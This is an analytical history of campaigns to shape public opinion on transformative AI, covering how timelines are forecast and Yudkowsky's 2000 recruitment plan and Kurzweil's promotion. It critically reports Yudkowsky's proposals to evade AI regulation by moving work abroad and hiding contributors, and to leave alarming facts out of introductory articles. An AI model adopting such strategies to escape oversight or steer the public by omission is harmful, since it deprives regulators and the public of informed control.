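# Strategies for shaping public opinion on transformative AI and its timelines

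## What advocates want the public to believe, and how opinion and forecasts are measured

Since the 1990s, people who expect machines to overtake human intelligence have tried to influence what the public thinks of the prospect. Some wanted the public to welcome it, while others wanted people to fear it and support slowing it down or banning it. Their choice of methods has always depended partly on how soon they expect it to happen. An advocate who expects it in thirty years rather than three has time to persuade scientists first and approach newspapers later.

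The oldest term in use is the *Singularity*, the supposed point at which machines more intelligent than people make the future hard to predict or control. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, in print by 1958, and to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who in 1983 published the first claim that it was inevitable. There are at least nine overlapping theories of what the Singularity would be, including an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines design better machines, which then design better ones still. The researchers who took part in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) used "singularity", "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" in much the same way.

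*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky proposed this definition in 2016, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It depends only on the AI's effects, so people can use it without settling whether the machine thinks. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is defined by ability, as AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

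Of these, AGI causes the most trouble, because forecasters interpret "most" and "as well as" differently. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much harder test. The system must be on sale, must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and may cost no more than five times as much as the human. Another source of confusion, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), is that an ability can exist inside a laboratory well before it spreads into products, and can spread into products well before it changes wages or productivity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts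 no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

### Three beliefs and three groups

Campaigns about transformative AI try to change what people believe about whether it is possible, whether it is near, and whether it is good or bad. Fisher and Severini argue that public debate about whether AI's transformation of society will help or harm tends to skip the logically prior question of whether AI will transform society at all. Their example is the statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. Within two weeks the UN Secretary-General was citing it as the judgement of "scientists and experts", although experts disagreed then, and still do, about whether transformative AI is coming.

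The three beliefs can change independently. The philosopher John Searle denied that a machine could have genuine intelligence, and someone who shares that view has no arrival date to predict. People who expect human-level AI only in the distant future can still be enthusiastic about AI. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a survey that asked 1,026 Swedes separately whether various developments would happen, when they would happen, and what hopes and fears they had about them. Nearly half were mainly optimistic about AI, while many put human-level AI more than twenty years away. Expecting AI sooner need not change people's politics either. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), respondents who read forecasts with earlier arrival dates became slightly more worried, but their views on government safety nets did not change significantly.

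Even the third belief doesn't fit on a single scale from good to bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) found that 68.3% of the AI researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction, so a promoter and a risk advocate could each quote the survey truthfully.

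Still, the beliefs are at least partly connected. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that experts who want more general systems built as fast as possible hold distinctly different technical beliefs from experts who want AGI never built. The survey shows a correlation but does not establish whether the technical beliefs lead to the preference or the preference influences the technical beliefs.

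Three groups compete for the public's agreement:

- *Promoters* want the public to welcome advanced AI and its fast development.
- *Risk advocates* want the public to see advanced AI as dangerous and to support caution, delay or a ban.
- *Sceptics* want the public to discount the promises and the warnings alike.

Each group has its own reasons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that technology improves exponentially and will soon produce an "unimaginably great" future. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses the pessimists as naive ideologues or as opportunists who would profit from regulation. The signatories of the 2023 statement included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, who left Google that month over his fears about the technology's direction. Sceptics' views are more varied. The economist Daron Acemoglu declines to forecast more than ten years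 ahead and warns against "AI hype", arguing that systems that learn from human behaviour will mostly reproduce it. Other economists estimate that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, which is hard to reconcile with accelerating progress. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres regard the optimists' programme as political ideology with little science in it.

Promoters and risk advocates usually agree that transformative AI is possible and fairly near, but disagree about whether it is good. This agreement is awkward for risk advocates because, as Fisher and Severini observe, belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. A warning that convinces people of AI's power may therefore lead some to compete to build it, as well as leading others to oppose it.

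### Where the dates come from

A *timeline* is an estimate of when such AI will arrive, and a useful one spreads probability over a range of years. The most direct way to get one is to ask experts. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Each respondent asked about timing gave three points, for example the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and averaged the curves.

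The *median year* is the year at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, so half of the probability lies after it, and it need not be the most likely year. The method is also biased toward such AI eventually arriving, because a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually. The fitted curve therefore cannot represent a respondent's view that there is a real chance such AI will never come.

Other surveyors account for the possibility that AGI never arrives by splitting the question in two. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does, and the median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), which a headline saying that experts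 expect AGI by 2050 would miss. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens around 2057 on a straight line between the published points. This estimate is rough because it combines medians of separate answers, and perhaps no single expert holds exactly these views. The panel was also forecasting when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when AGI is actually built.

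Questions about what a panel will conclude are easy to misread. An earlier question asked experts on the same panel to estimate what share of panelists would choose each of several scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised the institute's report for presenting these estimates as the probabilities of the scenarios, and the institute later corrected it. The two can differ enormously. If every panelist will choose the same scenario, the right forecast of its share is 100%, however unlikely the scenario looked beforehand.

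The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group's median forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 17 years away, and the second group's was 34. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a larger difference. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the team could not explain the gap. One possible explanation is that respondents to the occupations question had first thought through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Another is that only the tasks question included the condition that science continues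 "without major negative disruption", which excluded a great war or a collapse from the estimate.

Survey researchers often call such differences framing effects. In campaigning, *framing* has the broader meaning of changing which considerations people weigh, rather than giving them new facts.

Forecasting platforms are a second source of dates. On Metaculus, the best known, anyone may enter a forecast and revise it, and the site scores forecasters once the outcome is known. The combined forecast moves within days of a new model's release, whereas a survey may take a year. At one point, the forecast for the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a lower quartile of December 2025, a median of October 2027 and an upper quartile of March 2032. The upper quartile was 53 months after the median, and the lower quartile was 22 months before it. Timeline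 forecasts are often skewed like this, and campaigners who quote only the median leave the skew out.

Metaculus needs a test for AGI that somebody can check. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, makes the fair objection that the platform's definition is too strict because it includes robotics, and too lax because it leaves out long-running independent work and new scientific insight. The forecasters are also volunteers who are unusually interested in AI.

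The third method is to extend a trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and perhaps faster towards the end. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill a forty-hour week takes a little over five doublings, which is about three years at seven months per doubling, or under two years at four months. It is hard to know whether the trend will hold, and whether success on test tasks amounts to AGI.

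These methods can't be checked against a track record, because AGI has arrived at most once. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. They rate the general movement towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any particular year as a weak one. They add that forecasts can alter what they predict. Gordon Moore, whose "law" about computer chips became the industry's planning target, called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A published timeline can likewise attract money and talent, or prompt regulation.

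### Attitude and salience

Pollsters usually measure attitudes by naming a subject and asking people to place themselves on a scale. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents rated AI from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk") and then rated their agreement that AI requires regulation. Respondents can answer such questions without having thought about AI before. They also don't have to choose between regulation and other things they may want, such as a tax cut or a hospital.

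*Salience* is how much an issue is on people's minds, rather than what they say about it when asked. The standard American measure is an open-ended question from Gallup (2026), "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In February 2026, according to *Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026), 29% named government or political leadership, 20% immigration and 11% the economy in general. Immigration had been at 10% a month earlier, so salience can double in weeks.

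A large majority can want AI regulated while almost nobody names it as the country's main problem. If 70 people in 100 want regulation but decide their vote on immigration or prices, a legislator who ignores them on AI risks few votes. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found something similar among 11,418 respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy. People knew little about AI, were widely pessimistic about its effect on jobs and wanted government to act, yet AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in any of the three countries. The team also recorded whether people signed online petitions, which takes a little more commitment than ticking a box.

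Gallup asks about the most important problem *today*, so even someone who fears superintelligence in 2045 might answer "inflation". A low score for AI shows that it is not a present political priority, but people may still worry about it.

### How dates bear on strategy

*Field-building* means recruiting and funding researchers and institutions, as opposed to addressing the general public. A field-building programme, such as training a cohort of safety researchers, might need five years to produce results. If *p* is the chance that transformative AI arrives before then, the programme's expected value is 1 − *p* times its full value. A 10% chance leaves 90% of the full value, and a 40% chance leaves 60%.

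A press campaign, by comparison, pays off almost at once and is worth 0.7. At 10% the training is the better choice, and at 40% the press campaign is. The better choice changes at 30%. An advocate could switch from one to the other without changing their mind about how dangerous AI is or about the merits of either programme.

The probability that forecasters give to early dates matters here, and a median year does not show it. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, but also a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027, about four years after the survey.

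The example assumes that the programme is worth nothing if AI arrives before year five and its full value otherwise, that there are no costs, and that a benefit in five years counts as much as one now. Sarma and colleagues partly support the first assumption by conceding that, on the shortest credible timelines, many of the investments they discuss would not mature in time to be useful. But half-trained researchers may be of some use. If an interrupted programme keeps half its value, then with a 40% chance of AI arriving before year five it is worth 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8, and training again beats the press campaign.

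The example also assumes that the advocate's actions don't affect the arrival date, but a campaign for delay is meant to change it. If such a campaign cut the five-year chance of arrival from 40% to 20%, it would raise the value of the original training programme from 0.6 to 0.8. A risk advocate choosing between the campaign and the programme would have to count that gain as a benefit of the campaign.

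## First plans for spreading the idea, 1993–2004

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, who had called the Singularity inevitable ten years earlier, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he also considered how awareness of this prospect would spread. He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had perhaps felt it first, because their extrapolations kept ending in a future they could not describe. He expected critics of machine intelligence to have "good press" for some time, since it was probably foolish to expect a mind from hardware weaker than a brain. If he was right, opinion would change as hardware improved, and advocates could do little to speed up the change.

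The idea already had an eager audience on the Extropian mailing list, an online forum for libertarian transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome their biological limits). In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and others debated the Singularity with Vinge on the list, including whether people could understand posthuman minds (*Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, 1998). In 1999, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and *Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, brought similar expectations to general readers. Both men thought machines would match human intelligence within a few decades.

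Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old contributor to the Extropian list, went further on 1 January 2000 by announcing a plan for changing people's minds. His announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), gave a target date of 2010 and linked to a document of about 400 kilobytes. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that he was describing how to change the future rather than predicting it. He wanted to build a *seed AI*, a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, getting better at redesign each time. Volunteers would write the core software in the open, businesses would build an industry on it, and a new nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the rest.

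### Gaining supporters without making opponents

Yudkowsky called the work of persuasion *memetics*, after "meme", a word for an idea that spreads from person to person. Its two aims were to gain supporters, whether active or merely sympathetic, and to avoid creating opponents. No group was directly opposing the project yet, and he wanted to keep it that way for as long as possible.

These aims conflict, because an article that reaches a possible supporter usually reaches possible opponents too. Yudkowsky listed the circumstances that would make the path easiest: rich believers in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in seed AI, company heads who didn't object to using AI, and supercomputer vendors who either believed or would "turn a blind eye". Politicians would not interfere, television broadcasters would show no interest, and people who feared technology would be worrying about something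 else.

He had imagined the ideal outcome more playfully ten weeks earlier, in *>H: The next 100 months* (1999). In that story, the Singularity Institute borrows the world's spare computing power for 8 January 2008 and issues a press release full of jargon that never uses the word "Singularity". The program begins rewriting itself wholesale at 9 a.m. Eastern time, and the Singularity follows at 2 p.m., leaving the public "No time to panic". An invented Terrahuman Foundation regularly denounces the Institute, but after five years of debate the press has mostly lost interest.

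In the plan he admitted that such a quiet path was probably impossible, because the idea was so catchy that someone else would spread it if its supporters did not. He therefore saw no point in toning down the advanced websites. He expected hostile readers to accuse the group of plotting the end of humanity whatever it admitted, and thought it better to spread favourable versions of the idea before hostile ones circulated.

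Yudkowsky expected a substantial part of the population to react badly, some out of deep moral principle and others from reflexes picked up from *Star Trek*. He thought the United States was unlikely to ban AI research completely unless the Singularity became a major public issue, and that limits on government funding and disclosure rules were likelier. He proposed to fight such measures and, if they passed, to evade them. The group would keep copies of its work in several countries, be ready to move to Australia or if necessary China, and prepare for contributors to work anonymously behind encryption. He saw "some slight chance" that legislators would reconsider a ban if they realized it would only send the project abroad.

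He even changed the technical design because he feared opposition. In earlier drafts, as in the 2008 story, the final program ran on computers all over the Internet. That design would have required a great deal of publicity and given regulators and protesters an obvious target, so he switched to rented supercomputers.

### Whom to address first

The people Yudkowsky wanted most were Singularitarians. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. An older definition had covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would lead to a singularity, but he changed it because he wanted people who would act. He also thought that members who privately identified the Singularity with a religious apocalypse should ideally mention this once at most, because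 publicity would attract many others with this belief and could ruin the idea's reputation.

Recruitment would begin with founders, donors, writers and exceptional programmers. He would look for them through Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, and science fiction magazines such as *Analog*. Once the Institute existed and looked reputable, he would try to win over Silicon Valley as a whole through articles in *Wired* and admired figures such as Eric Raymond, an advocate of open-source software. He ruled out approaching such people directly because they shielded themselves from strangers. Instead, an article had to interest them enough that they made contact first.

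Yudkowsky planned to address the general public last, and only when he had to or when the group could withstand a public controversy. He saw a danger that if they waited too long, somebody else would make the first impression. Still, he thought that if the Singularity could arrive without ever becoming a question of public policy, maybe it should.

His one numerical estimate explains much of this order. He reckoned that it took at least 1,000 readers to produce one helpful recruit, counting people who had read the article rather than visits to a web page. An article with 100,000 readers would therefore bring in at most 100 recruits. He expected about ten times as many from an equally large audience already comfortable with radical technology. He based the 1,000-reader figure on the response to one of his own websites and offered it only as an order of magnitude.

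A small audience also produces fewer opponents, an advantage the estimate leaves out. Yudkowsky gave no rate for this, but suppose, for illustration, that one reader in 500 becomes an active opponent. The article with 100,000 ordinary readers then produces 100 recruits and 200 opponents. The article with 10,000 chosen readers also produces 100 recruits, but only 20 opponents, and probably fewer because these readers are harder to alarm. A project that needs a few dozen able people and no votes therefore has little to gain from the larger audience.

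His budget also left the general public for later. The Institute could run one or two software projects with $100,000 to $1 million, but it would need around $10 million to pay writers and recruiters, and $100 million or more for "mass evangelism". Most of the money would have to come from rich individuals, since he noted that even charities that asked for small gifts typically got 80% of their funds from a few large donors. In the early years, then, the general public could supply little of the talent or money he was looking for and could oppose his work, so he was mostly proposing field-building.

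### How much to tell a newcomer

Yudkowsky used a scale of *future shock levels* to decide what a given audience could bear to hear. A person's level is the most radical technology they can accept without shock. Level 0 is everyday technology, and level 1 is the existing frontier as a reader of *Wired* would know it. Level 2 includes medical immortality and interplanetary travel, which the average science-fiction fan can contemplate calmly. Level 3 includes human-level AI and nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things molecule by molecule. Level 4 is the Singularity. In *Re: META*, from October 2000, Yudkowsky complained that people were using the scale to measure what fascinated them, when he had designed it to measure what no longer shocked them. He placed New Age believers at about minus 3 because pyramids could still impress them.

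The general rule was to avoid jumps of more than two levels. A science-fiction fan at level 2 could read about the Singularity, and a *Wired* reader at level 1 could read about human-level AI. A person at level 0 could get only as far as level 2, but Yudkowsky thought it impossible to say much about the Singularity below level 3. He conceded that general audiences, the largest group, might have to make a jump of three levels. He believed that a greater shock would strengthen any reaction, whether good or bad.

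The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, called the scale "a key tool of memetic engineering" in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*. It did not endorse any level as correct, but it suggested that careful wording could move people up the scale and make level 4 ideas friendlier to newcomers. A former Singularitarian commenting on *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* later pointed out that being comfortable with an idea is different from believing it, and that the higher levels look more correct mainly to people who have already reached them. Someone could discuss the Singularity calmly, think it nonsense, and still rank at level 4.

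Yudkowsky also divided the message among three kinds of document, according to how familiar readers were with the idea. A *first-step document* was an article, interview or introductory web page for people who had probably never heard of the Singularity. It gave the addresses of *second-step documents*, which were websites for readers curious enough to look further. *Third-step documents*, including the plan itself, held the technical and strategic detail.

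An introductory article for readers at levels 1 and 2 could discuss AI and nanotechnology and say that nobody can know what enhanced minds would do. But Yudkowsky advised leaving out "Powers", his word for godlike minds, and the feedback by which machines would improve themselves. That feedback was central to his own argument. Some of his doubts also appeared only near the end of the reading sequence. In *Singularity Analysis*, which he listed among the third-step documents, he allowed that self-improvement might stall, possibly at exactly the human level, and that the Extropian thinker Max More could be right.

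### The ten suggestions

The day after announcing the plan, Yudkowsky (2000) condensed his advice into ten mock commandments in *Memetics*. Three concern tone. Advocates should ask people to take the subject seriously, keep their own sense of humour, and make the audience feel whatever they themselves feel strongly. Under another, they should use enough future shock for the audience to notice, but not enough to scare it away. Anders Sandberg (2000) replied on the Extropian list, in *Re: Memetics*, that far too many transhumanists missed this point.

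Advocates were advised not to argue on a critic's terms or let an interview follow the script that a technophobe expects. They were told to break the script by applying future shock, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to ration it. Because 2,500 words cannot cover the subject, two suggestions were that an article should point to web pages and that the caveats should go there too. The tenth suggestion was that everything an advocate says must be true.

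The remaining two are about framing. Yudkowsky thought his audience had learned to regard a wish for immortality or riches as unacceptable, so he advised advocates to first offer knowledge and an end to the suffering of the poor. He also advised them to answer quasi-religious objections with higher feelings of their own, such as the courage to face the unknown, and not to rail against superstition, because he thought nobody abandons a whole outlook on a stranger's word.

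Kurzweil has made the kind of promise that Yudkowsky advised saving for later. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he hopes that AI will recreate his dead father from 50 boxes of papers and belongings, DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew him. It would take an experiment to find out whether this attracts or repels more people than a promise to end poverty, and Yudkowsky had only his own experience as evidence.

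### Omission and the ban on lying

Yudkowsky forbade advocates to lie or to appeal to emotions they would not rely on themselves, but he also told them to leave out whatever would frighten a newcomer. He reconciled these instructions with a rule he called *invariance under the whole story*. An introductory article may reduce the scale and detail of what is coming, as long as the reasoning and emotions it builds up survive when the reader learns the rest.

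Yudkowsky's example was a reader who pictures the Singularity as a group of benevolent, moderately superhuman people working for the common good. Yudkowsky expected AIs to rewrite the solar system at the molecular level. A writer who shared his view but presented the modest picture as a forecast would break the rule twice, because he would be asserting something he did not believe and the reader would eventually find out. But the writer could stay vague about what form superhuman help would take and let readers imagine whatever they could cope with. Those who read on would conclude that they had imagined it badly, without feeling deceived.

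He acknowledged that traditional journalists regard a partial account designed to make a better impression as a form of lying, and in 1990 that would have been hard to dispute. He thought the Web had changed this, because an article could now tell readers where to find everything else. He also defended presenting the Singularity's appeal before its risks. He argued that people who have felt the appeal first may become more able to accept that the risks are necessary, and that those who follow the links can check the author's judgement. He added that it would be unethical to use people's attachment to the Singularity to persuade them that there were no risks.

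This is a serious defence, and Yudkowsky's conduct partly supports it, since he put the whole plan online, including the passages about evading regulation. But it applies only to readers who followed the links. Yudkowsky knew that some would finish an article and look no further, and they would keep the mild impression its vagueness had encouraged.

Scale also matters. Someone might welcome a few brilliant new scientists but object strongly to having the Earth taken apart, purely because of the size of the change. That person would reject Yudkowsky's view that the benefits, the risks and the moral structure were the same at either scale. Yudkowsky recommended the omissions because he expected the missing parts to create opposition. Such omissions are compatible with a ban on false statements, but they are hard to reconcile with the usual reason for the ban, which is that people should be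 able to make up their own minds.

Some of his practical advice seems to fail even his own rule. He advised against mentioning in an introductory article that an organised group of Singularitarians existed. A reader who later found out that the author belonged to such a group, and had written the article partly to recruit for it, could reasonably feel misled. The press release in his 2008 story breaks the rule more seriously, because its readers would learn the full truth only as they lived through the events.

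### A deadline that left no time for consent

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology more than AI. He expected it to bring weapons capable of destroying all life on Earth, and thought that only a superhuman intelligence could be relied on to prevent their use. He estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He expected AI in 2020. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, and even odds of arriving by 2012. He later moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of new breakthroughs and investments. He therefore expected nanotechnology to arrive about ten years before AI unless somebody sped up AI development.

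Yudkowsky's figures show why he set a target of 2010 but preferred 2005. If his whole probability curve for nanotechnology moves two years earlier along with its midpoint, and the 35% outside the narrower range is split equally between early and late arrival, nanotechnology has a 17.5% chance of arriving before 2005 and a 50% chance of arriving before 2010. A seed AI finished in 2005 would therefore have about a four-in-five chance of arriving before nanotechnology, compared with an even chance for one finished in 2010.

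By the same numbers, a national debate about AI that delayed the project from 2005 to 2010 would have raised the chance of losing the race by 32.5 percentage points, and Yudkowsky thought that losing could well mean extinction. An advocate with those beliefs would be reluctant to take five years to win over the public. He would also reject a moratorium, because pausing AI research would not slow the development of the weapons.

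The conclusion depends on beliefs for which he had little evidence. He did not explain where most of his dates came from, and he admitted that he found the descent into nanotechnological war hard to visualise. Others also expected rapid progress. The Foresight Institute, in *Burning Man 2000*, quoted a *New York Times* report that mass-produced molecular circuits might be possible by about 2010. But making such circuits would fall far short of building a weapon that can sterilise a planet, and no such weapon had appeared by 2010 or by 2020.

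Even with more time, Yudkowsky would not have put the matter to a vote. He regarded the deepest questions about the Singularity as engineering questions that whoever best understood the AI should settle. If a board or a democracy of Singularitarians could decide them, he asked, why not the government? He doubted that even "a planetary plebiscite" would help. He also distrusted his own side, and wanted engineers to be free to take the code and leave if the Institute's directors interfered.

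*The Singularitarian Principles* said that anyone who wanted a Singularity for himself alone was not a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky wrote that a Singularitarian had to be willing to share whatever happened to most of humanity. This requirement rules out a private grab for power, but it gives no say to people who would rather not take the risk, even if the risk-takers are willing to share their fate.

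### From speed to safety

The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, and Yudkowsky soon added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete. He now thought a private research team might be able to design the seed AI without an AI industry, and the Institute did not intend to develop it as open source. A private team needed even fewer people's help, so it had even less reason to seek publicity. The Institute did pursue some of the original plan. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the Institute's later name, records the launch of a project to create Flare, a programming language he had proposed in the plan.

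The second, deeper change was that Yudkowsky became less sure a superintelligent mind would be ethical. In the plan, his nightmare was a board of directors that lost its nerve when the seed AI was almost ready and demanded unworkable safeguards, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He considered leaving the AI alone a risk that a mature person had to accept. He had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be supremely ethical. By April 2001, when he revised *The Singularitarian Principles*, he still thought this probable, but he no longer knew whether such a mind's ethics would take the form of kindness. He wrote that the idea of "Friendly AI" had made things "a bit more complicated".

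Friendly AI is AI that its makers have designed to be benevolent. That June, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) distinguished the problem of creating a mind from the question of whether creating it would benefit the world, and described the design features that benevolence would require. Yudkowsky's main subject was now the goals of an AI, which in 2000 a nervous board was not supposed to change.

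Yudkowsky was still promoting the idea in January 2002, when he wrote in *Singularity Fun Theory* against the fear that an endless life would be boring. Later, on his personal website, he called everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". He also argued there that a mind that can modify itself precisely will tend to keep its original motives, so the goals of the first such mind may decide the future. *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a compiler's list of his work, sets a later cutoff and treats everything he wrote on AI before 2006 as out of date.

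The new view changed what he could say to the public. In 2000 he had believed that each capable programmer who joined the effort brought a rescue closer. But if a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, recruiting programmers might hasten disaster instead, and spreading enthusiasm for AI in general was no longer clearly good. An introductory article also had to mention the danger, because his own rule required that its reasoning still hold once readers knew the whole story. An argument for building AI quickly would not hold once they learned that AI might kill everyone.

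He had blamed much of the public's fear of AI on bad television, but he now agreed with fearful people that the machines might be dangerous, although for different reasons. He still wanted to create a superhuman mind, which was the Institute's purpose, so he did not yet advocate a delay or a ban. He now promoted building one on the condition that its makers first knew how to give it good goals.

Yudkowsky abandoned the openness of the original plan. Years later, in the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told the science journalist John Horgan that he imagined an isolated island where highly paid researchers could work on AI without publishing results that would bring "the end of the world" closer. He gave the idea roughly zero chance of happening, and he did not think any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very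 long.

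## Books, conferences and disputes over publicity, 2005–2012

By 2005 Yudkowsky believed that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, but many people who came across the Singularity in the next few years encountered Ray Kurzweil's far more cheerful version. Kurzweil had won the US National Medal of Technology for his inventions, which included machines that recognise text and speech. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) promised general readers a time "when humans transcend biology", basing this on a trend that anyone could plot on a graph.

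### Growth curves and the promise of long life

Kurzweil's argument began with computer chips, which had been improving exponentially for decades. The usual objection was that engineers would eventually be unable to make transistors any smaller. Kurzweil told ACM Ubiquity, a computing magazine, that engineers had reached a similar limit with vacuum tubes and switched to transistors. He said the integrated circuit was the fifth technology to sustain this growth, and he expected a sixth to replace it.

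In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) gave that name to a general pattern of exponential growth, which he thought applied to human culture as well as to machines. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty. He argued that most people badly underestimate distant changes because they assume the present pace will continue. He expected the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the current rate, roughly a thousand times as much as the twentieth had brought. He caught readers' attention by announcing at the start that anyone who read and understood the essay would get $40 trillion.

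He could use the curve to answer doubters by saying they assumed progress was linear. But someone can accept all the data on computing power and still doubt that more computing power will produce a mind, or that progress in general follows the same curve.

In *Reinventing Humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) said that revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would eradicate illness, end hunger and poverty, eliminate pollution and let people live as long as they chose. Yudkowsky had advised saving immortality for later, but Kurzweil presented it alongside the other promises.

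In *[News Archive] November 2006* (2006), a robot-vision researcher wrote that superhuman AI within 20 to 30 years seemed more and more feasible, and recommended Kurzweil's book to scientists and the public alike. Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near*, the publisher's own selection of quotations, includes a *Publishers Weekly* reviewer who found Kurzweil's vision surprisingly plausible, though inevitably unconvincing in places. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was sympathetic but unpersuaded. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he worried more about human idiocy on a planetary scale, and admitted that emotions and experience coloured his own outlook as much as Kurzweil's.

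### What a fixed date gains and risks

In questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil set the Singularity at 2045. He predicted that machines would by then be redesigning themselves too fast for people without technological enhancement to follow. He expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by the same year. In that test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

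A specific year is easy to report, and the Los Angeles Times put 2045 in a headline, *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. A date also lets readers work out what the forecast means for them. Someone who bought the book at forty would be eighty in 2045, and would have to live that long to benefit. Kurzweil, who would be 97 that year, had already co-written a book of health advice for such readers, subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*.

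That invites the suspicion that futurists predict transformative AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes, a pattern known as the Maes-Garreau law. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* described a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala that found no such pattern. Predictions clustered 15 to 25 years ahead in both the 1950s and the 2000s, and Kurzweil's 2029 was 24 years ahead. But according to a correction attached to the newsletter, the findings rest on an error in the dataset. This also weakens the claim, repeated by Sarma and colleagues, that experts predict AI timelines no better than anyone else, because it apparently relies on the same 95 predictions.

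Kurzweil's argument for 2045 is also weaker than the date's precision suggests. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts, reports in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that he chose the point at which new hardware would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The group could not see why that multiple should mark the singularity, or why the machines he expected in the early 2030s would not already have transformed society. If capacity doubles every year, lowering the threshold from a billion times to a million brings the date forward by ten years.

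In his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil nevertheless still expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, and people to connect their brains directly to it by 2045. Neither date has passed, and other people's estimates have moved towards the earlier one. In June 2008, *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine with more than 385,000 readers in engineering, ran a special report on the Singularity. According to Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), most contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the brain, but nearly all thought this was at least centuries away. The more recent medians from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute fall on either side of 2029, so Kurzweil's date is no longer unusual, though it may well be too early.

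Even if the prediction for 2029 proved accurate, most of the 2045 promise would remain untested, because ending disease and poverty depends on biology and politics as well as computing.

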